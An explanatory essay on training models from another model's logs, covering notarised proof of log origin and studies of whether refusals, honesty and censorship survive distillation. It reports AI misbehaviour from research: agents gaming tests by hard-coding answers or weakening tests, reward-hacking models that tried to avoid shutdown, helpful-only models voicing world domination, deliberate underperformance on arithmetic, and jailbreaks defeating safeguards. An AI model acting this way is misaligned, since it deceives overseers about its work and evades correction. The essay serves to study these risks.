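*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to prove which service sent an answer while hiding parts of the conversation. The user's computer and an independent notary jointly set up the encrypted connection to the provider's API, and neither can complete it alone. The notary can't read the text or tell which service the user contacted. It then signs a commitment to the exchange, a short value that fixes the contents without revealing them. The user can show selected parts to a buyer, who can check them against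 the notary's signature. The provider doesn't have to change anything.

Using a notary slows replies, and the delay grows as the conversation gets longer. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a reply took 1.8 seconds through the ordinary API, compared with 2.5 seconds for the first message and 6.6 seconds for the 32nd when a notary was used. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 4.6, 5.3 and 8.9 seconds. The researchers' own notaries could handle only 64 KB in each direction per connection, or roughly 16,000 tokens of English text. Coding agents often send far more than that in a single request.

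The buyer also has to trust the notary completely, as *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024) points out. A seller who controlled the notary could invent the whole exchange. If the seller had accessed the model through a reseller, the proof would show only that the answer came from the reseller's server.

The notary's proof doesn't show that a person wrote the prompts, so a seller could still have one agent write the developer's prompts while another did the coding. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) proposes a proof that a human composed a text, based on how they typed it. Typing rhythm can identify a person, so the system uses a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a fact without revealing the evidence. The buyer learns that the typing was consistent with a human author, but not who the author was. A person who retyped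 an AI's prompts might still pass.

The developer in the invoice session could use both methods to prove that a human wrote the prompts and that the responses came from Anthropic's server, while hiding the customers' names. But the buyer would presumably want the correction about rounding every line, and a colleague might recognise the company from it.

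## Whether safety training survives in models trained on another model's logs

A buyer with proof that Claude wrote every answer in a set of logs still doesn't know whether a model trained on them will be as careful as Claude. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, admit mistakes and respect the limits a user sets. There are two opposing arguments about whether that training carries over when another company's model learns from the answers.

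The inheritance argument is optimistic:

1. A carefully trained model's caution and honesty affect most of its answers, including ordinary ones about code or cooking.
2. A student picks up the general character of the answers it trains on, as Google DeepMind's filtering experiments suggest.
3. Logs from a careful model therefore make its students more careful, and trading them spreads good behaviour.

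The selection argument reaches the opposite conclusion:

1. Buyers want logs for skills such as coding, so sellers supply sessions that demonstrate those skills.
2. These sessions rarely contain a refusal or a hard moral choice, and some of a provider's protections never appear in the answers at all.
3. A student learns what the logs demonstrate, so it gains the skill without the restraint, and capability spreads faster than caution.

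The arguments differ on whether a model's caution shows slightly in all of its answers or mostly in a few that buyers have no reason to collect. Researchers can test this by training a student model on another model's harmless answers and checking whether the student also changes in other ways.

### Political censorship as a test case

Political censorship is convenient to study because it is easy to recognise and much stronger in some models than in others. In July 2026, CTGT, a San Francisco company that makes customised models, used DeepSeek V4 Flash to train GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, in finance. It then checked whether the trained model had also acquired DeepSeek's censorship. According to Semafor, a DeepSeek model's output denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the trained model's output described "internment-type facilities".

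A model that avoids all grim history could look censored when it is only squeamish. CTGT therefore wrote 152 pairs of questions, each with one about China and a similar one about somewhere else. CTGT's founder, posting as cgorlla, in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, gives the example of the Great Leap Forward, which caused a famine in China, and the Holodomor, a famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four models from American laboratories scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores closely tracked 96 human ones (a correlation of 0.948). The measure of censorship is

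gap = average score on Chinese questions − average score on matching questions

A model that was equally evasive about both famines would have a gap of zero. DeepSeek's gap on the main political questions was 45.45 points. Every student's gap stayed within 1 point of the gap of the model it started from.

CTGT has a commercial interest in this result. It sells distilled models, and its founder told Semafor that financial firms hesitate to use anything based on Chinese models, partly because they fear inherited censorship. The company says the models it sells do not use Chinese ones. It published its questions and code, so others can repeat the test.

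It was worth checking whether finance problems could teach a model about Tiananmen, though critics replied that nobody should expect them to. Cloud and colleagues had already found that one model's preference for owls could pass to another through lists of numbers. Still, the experiment is narrow. A passage from CTGT's write-up, quoted by one critic, lists only 176 training examples of one kind and 181 of another, and Dong and colleagues found that hidden traits can be faint with 10,000 examples and obvious with 40,000. CTGT also tested only one pair of models and did not test requests that would trigger general safety rules.

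The informal replication of Google DeepMind's study got nearly the opposite result. In Conmy (2026), *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Qwen's habit of denying facts about China passed to a small Llama model through answers on other subjects. One way to compare the two experiments is to calculate how far each student moved towards its teacher:

share transferred = (student after − student before) ÷ (teacher − student before)

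Llama's rate of denial rose from about 1% to 35%, compared with 44% for Qwen, so about 79% of the trait transferred. In CTGT's experiment, at most about 2% transferred, assuming GPT-OSS started with a gap near zero.

Several differences could explain this. Llama trained on about 20,000 answers on many subjects, and Conmy mentions early follow-up work suggesting that general political content may be responsible. Llama was also a base model with no settled way of answering questions, whereas OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS as an assistant. A company that builds an assistant from a base model, using another model's answers on every subject, has more reason to worry than one that adds a narrow skill to a finished model, much as CTGT did.

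The July 2026 study of model identity supports the same conclusion as CTGT's, and its data was not limited to finance. After training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers to 1,000 everyday questions, the study's largest Qwen model called itself Claude 40.3% of the time, compared with 4.0% after training on people's answers. The researchers also asked the Claude-trained model 20 questions on sensitive Chinese topics, five times each. It kept Qwen's political positions, calling Taiwan an inalienable part of China all five times, while Sonnet 4 called the island's status "complex and contested".

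If training a finished model on narrow logs doesn't pass on unwanted traits, there is little reason to expect it to pass on wanted ones. That would suit a bank that wants DeepSeek's arithmetic without its politics, but not a company that hopes Claude's answers will make its model more truthful about Taiwan.

CTGT's experiment doesn't support the Semafor columnist's argument that if censorship is so easy to remove, other guardrails must be too, because GPT-OSS never had DeepSeek's censorship. GPT-OSS kept its own political behaviour, which is weak evidence that a student model will also keep its own safety training.

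The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warns that companies can adapt and rename a Chinese model while it carries "the original model's training and behavior" into other products. This differs from training an American model on Chinese logs, because the companies start with the Chinese model's weights and have to train out any behavior they don't want. CTGT's result is therefore no evidence that a renamed copy of DeepSeek would be free of censorship.

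### Refusals before and after distillation

In 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style and became less toxic, but gained little in accuracy. This was early support for the argument that a model can inherit safe behavior from the model whose logs it is trained on. However, the researchers started with base models, which had no safety training to lose, while many companies now fine-tune models that already refuse harmful requests.

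Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, measured how distillation affects refusals of harmful requests. They distilled larger Llama, Gemma and Qwen models into small models from the same family, using a standard set of about 15,000 harmless instructions. The small models trained on human-written answers and on the larger model's probabilities for each token, which provide more information than a log does. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the small models on the human-written answers alone. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests in two tests.

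| Student and test | Before training | Human answers only | With a teacher | With a teacher, no chat markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% | 14.3% |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% | 27.4% |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
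| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% | 34.9% |

Every student that trained with a teacher in the ordinary chat format became less safe, even though developers had trained the teachers to refuse. According to the inheritance argument, these students should have become safer, or at least ended up safer than students that learned from people alone. Compared with training on human answers alone, having a teacher made a student at most 1.8 percentage points safer, and it made Llama 17 points less safe on HarmBench.

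The last column shows the results when the researchers left out the special markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. Most of the damage disappeared, except in Llama's HarmBench result, but the students also improved less at following instructions. Budathoki and colleagues suggest that models associate refusal with these markers, so training on thousands of cheerful, compliant answers in the same format weakens the association.

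Activations provide some support for this. The researchers averaged activations to find the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, much as Blank and colleagues did for animal preferences. In Gemma, the direction after ordinary distillation had a cosine similarity of 0.53 with the original, where 1 would mean no change. After distillation without the markers, the similarity was 0.99. Ordinary distillation had apparently made Gemma worse at telling the two kinds of request apart, as well as more willing to answer.

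These models had 2 or 3 billion parameters and were trained with LoRA, and larger models may retain more of their safety training. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, discussed below, included control runs that trained Claude Haiku 4.5 and two larger Qwen models on harmless data, and these models still refused most harmful requests.

Adding the teacher's refusals to the training data can make a student model less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* describes three students trained on refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini. All three became easier to trick into harmful answers, by up to 16.6 percentage points. Much of the decline in safety came from nuanced "boundary" refusals, and removing them reduced or even reversed it. A student may copy the helpful part of a nuanced refusal without learning what the teacher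 would withhold, though this is a guess.

Refusals can transfer when researchers design the data for that purpose. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher model steered so strongly towards caution that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests. The students became safer without copying this excessive refusal. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), safety data from a Qwen model raised the average safety score of a similar-sized DeepSeek model by 14.3 points. However, training the Qwen model on the DeepSeek model's safety data lowered Qwen's reasoning score by 22.6 points.

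In *DART* (2026), which did not use such a design, the student model learned to reason about when people's demographic differences should affect an answer, but it did not learn the restraint that kept its teacher's answers harmless. The researchers suggest that distillation may pass on explicit knowledge but lose implicit limits.

The loss of caution seems to transfer more easily. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues weakened the refusals of two teacher models by different amounts and trained students only on the teachers' harmless answers. The students also became more willing to help with harmful requests. The transfer ratio, which compares the change in the student with the change in the teacher, reached 0.61 for Qwen and about 0.3 for Llama. The experiments used only two models, and the students presumably started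 from the same weights as their teachers, so a buyer training an unrelated model should expect less transfer.

Researchers have studied honesty less than refusal. The best evidence comes from Conmy's 660 questions about China, where training Llama on honest answers from a Gemma model cut its denials to about 5%. Honesty transferred because the data covered the situations in which Llama had been dishonest. A buyer of coding sessions gets few such examples about anything other than code.

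### The accused laboratories' models

In its February post about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards". Two sentences later, it made the weaker claim that they are "unlikely to retain" safeguards. It described no tests of either claim. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) is more careful, warning that malicious actors may copy a model's abilities "without necessarily replicating the accompanying safety measures".

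Government evaluators have tested several of the accused laboratories' models, and the results don't support the strong version of Anthropic's claim. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when the evaluators used a public jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. All 31 public attacks that try to hijack an agent through its emails or documents failed. But GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks that involved developing software exploits without an obviously malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than the other Chinese models.

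When UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 for *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it did not refuse to develop exploits or attack a simulated company network. In *Security Stress Test*, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every plainly harmful request, but simple jailbreaks nearly always worked. In 2025, NIST, CAISI's parent agency, found that a common jailbreak got an earlier DeepSeek model to answer 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These models have safeguards, but they are weaker than American ones and sometimes very easy to get around.

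It is harder to say whether distillation is the reason. American agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai of distilling American models, yet CAISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 more cautious than the other two companies' models. Each company also decides how much safety training to do after copying the skills it wants. Isolating the effect of distillation would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers, which nobody outside these companies can do.

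Part of the difference also comes from protections outside the models. Toner (2026) testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee that leading American companies monitor for misuse, try to prevent it and report it, "with mixed success". Training a student model on Claude's logs can teach it to write Claude's refusals but can't reproduce Anthropic's ability to ban an account. CAISI tested the American models' safeguards with these outside protections switched on, including separate programs that block dangerous subjects. It tested the Chinese models without any, since people who run them on their own servers wouldn't have them. The comparison fairly represents what users can get, but it exaggerates the difference in what the models themselves have learned.

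A provider's outer protections may also keep some dangerous skills out of its logs. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test of exploit development, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% with their outer protections off. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking answers, so a lab that trains on Claude's outputs would collect few such answers. This explanation could be right, but a generally weaker model would also do worst on the hardest tasks. Missing skills are also a fragile safeguard, because Kimi K3 attempted the attacks whenever the evaluators asked, and Moonshot could teach it those skills by other means.

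Even well-learned refusals offer limited protection in models with public weights. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing such safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Caution learned from another model's logs would still help ordinary users, who mostly run models without modifying them.

### What buyers select for

OpenTrain AI advertises a payment of $3 for a coding trace verified with evidence such as passing tests. Suppose an agent stops halfway through a task and explains that it cannot finish without breaking a rule the developer set. This may be the most useful part of the session for teaching restraint, but the contributor would earn nothing because the session produced no finished program or passing test.

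An agent that quietly cheats does earn the $3. It might write code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected answers, or weaken the test, as the agent in the invoice session offered to do. If a is the number of sessions that honestly solve a task and b the number that pass by cheating, then the share of cheats after a buyer keeps only passing sessions is

b ÷ (a + b)

Suppose that out of 1,000 sessions, 500 succeed honestly, 25 cheat and 475 fail. Removing the failures raises the share of sessions that cheat from 2.5% to 4.8%. If the tasks are harder, and only 50 sessions succeed honestly while 25 still cheat, a third of the remaining sessions are cheating. Buyers have the most reason to pay for logs of hard tasks. The session counts are invented, but in its analysis of SWE-chat, Transluce found exaggerated claims of success in 1.8% of sessions.

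Models can learn a general habit of cheating from examples of it. In 2025, Mia Taylor and colleagues trained models on about a thousand conversations in which an assistant exploited a flawed method of scoring harmless tasks. The models went on to game the scoring of new tasks, and GPT-4.1 sometimes also tried to avoid being shut down. Every conversation in the dataset showed cheating, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a few per cent of such conversations in a large collection of ordinary traces.

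Removing cheating solutions from the training data may not stop a model from learning to cheat. Also in 2025, Ariana Azarbal and colleagues prompted a model to cheat on coding problems, kept only the solutions in which it hadn't cheated, and trained it on them with the prompt removed. The model then cheated more than before. The researchers attribute this to the reasoning that came with the honest solutions, which dwelt on the tests and how to pass them. A buyer who checks only the final code would accept all of these traces.

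Logs can also omit the circumstances that made an answer acceptable. OpenAI gives vetted security professionals access for sensitive work that its models would refuse to do for others. If one of them sold a log of an agent breaking into a client's network with the client's permission, a model trained on that log could not learn from it that permission mattered unless the contract appeared in the prompt.

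It is important to distinguish logs without refusals from logs that show a model agreeing to harmful requests. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, from a research fellowship run by Anthropic and the training programme MATS, studied models that comply with every request. Researchers use such models to test how dangerous a system could be without refusals. One of them, a version of Qwen called Jinx, suggested crimes to users and wrote that it wanted world domination when asked ordinary questions. A compliant version of Claude Sonnet 4 gave much milder answers, mostly asking for fewer restrictions.

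The researchers then trained their own compliant models on maths problems and examples of an assistant agreeing to harmful requests. These models also became somewhat misaligned. They often expressed regret when asked about a harmful answer they had just given, so the training had apparently overridden their refusals without changing much else. Control models trained on harmless data instead of the harmful examples showed no serious misalignment.

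Some base models refused harmful requests after training on nothing but harmless maths. They must have learned this from their original training text, which contains many chatbot refusals. Coding logs are more like the maths problems than like the harmful requests, so the selection argument is too pessimistic in assuming that a student's restraint has to come from the logs. Not every base model did this, however, and Rosser and Lee found that coding problems did not teach their Olmo model to refuse.

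The researchers also repaired much of the damage by writing a description of the character they wanted and training the models on questions about it. This reduced the misalignment while keeping the compliance. The retrained models still tended to agree with users' delusions, and some deliberately did badly on arithmetic when doing well would have interfered with an assigned goal. A buyer of logs could do similar training to restore caution, but it costs money and doesn't make the model better at coding.

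### Many students of the same teacher

The advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI lists which American models each of six Chinese laboratories allegedly distilled. Claude models appear on all six lists and GPT models on all but MiniMax's. If the agencies are right, several of the most widely used open models were trained partly on outputs from the same American models, whose flaws could turn up in all of them.

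This matters to anyone who uses one model to check another. Suppose that a company has three models review its code, and each misses a certain kind of flaw with probability p. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it with probability p³. If with probability c they all behave as one, because they learned the same habit, the chance becomes

cp + (1 − c)p³

If p is 10%, three independent reviewers would all miss the flaw once in 1,000 times. If c is 30%, three reviewers would all miss it about once in 33 times. That is about 30 times as often as if they were independent, but still less often than a single reviewer, who would miss it once in 10 times.

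Real models do make similar mistakes. In a 2025 study of more than 350 models, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random errors on these four-option questions would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer agreed more often, as did larger and more accurate models, even across different developers. In the same year, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges favoured answers from models similar to themselves. If a laboratory trains a model on Claude's answers and has Claude grade the results, as DeepSeek allegedly did, Claude could give high marks to mistakes the model copied from it.

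These measurements do not show that distillation caused the similarity. Models also share much of their web text, and some questions invite a particular wrong answer from anyone. For example, Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus both gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with each other, presumably did not want this slant. Neither company's model had to learn it from the other's, since both companies train on Chinese text shaped by censorship.

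Evaluators can also miss a slant if they test in only one language. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, but only 7% in English. A comparison in English alone would have made the model seem much closer to its American rivals than it was.

A shared teacher model could spread good habits as well as bad ones, at least when the logs contain them. But a student model doesn't receive later corrections. If Anthropic discovers that Claude overlooks a security flaw and trains it to catch the flaw, Claude's users get the fix with the next version. Models that learned from the old logs will go on overlooking the flaw until their developers retrain them, and the developers may not know they need to.
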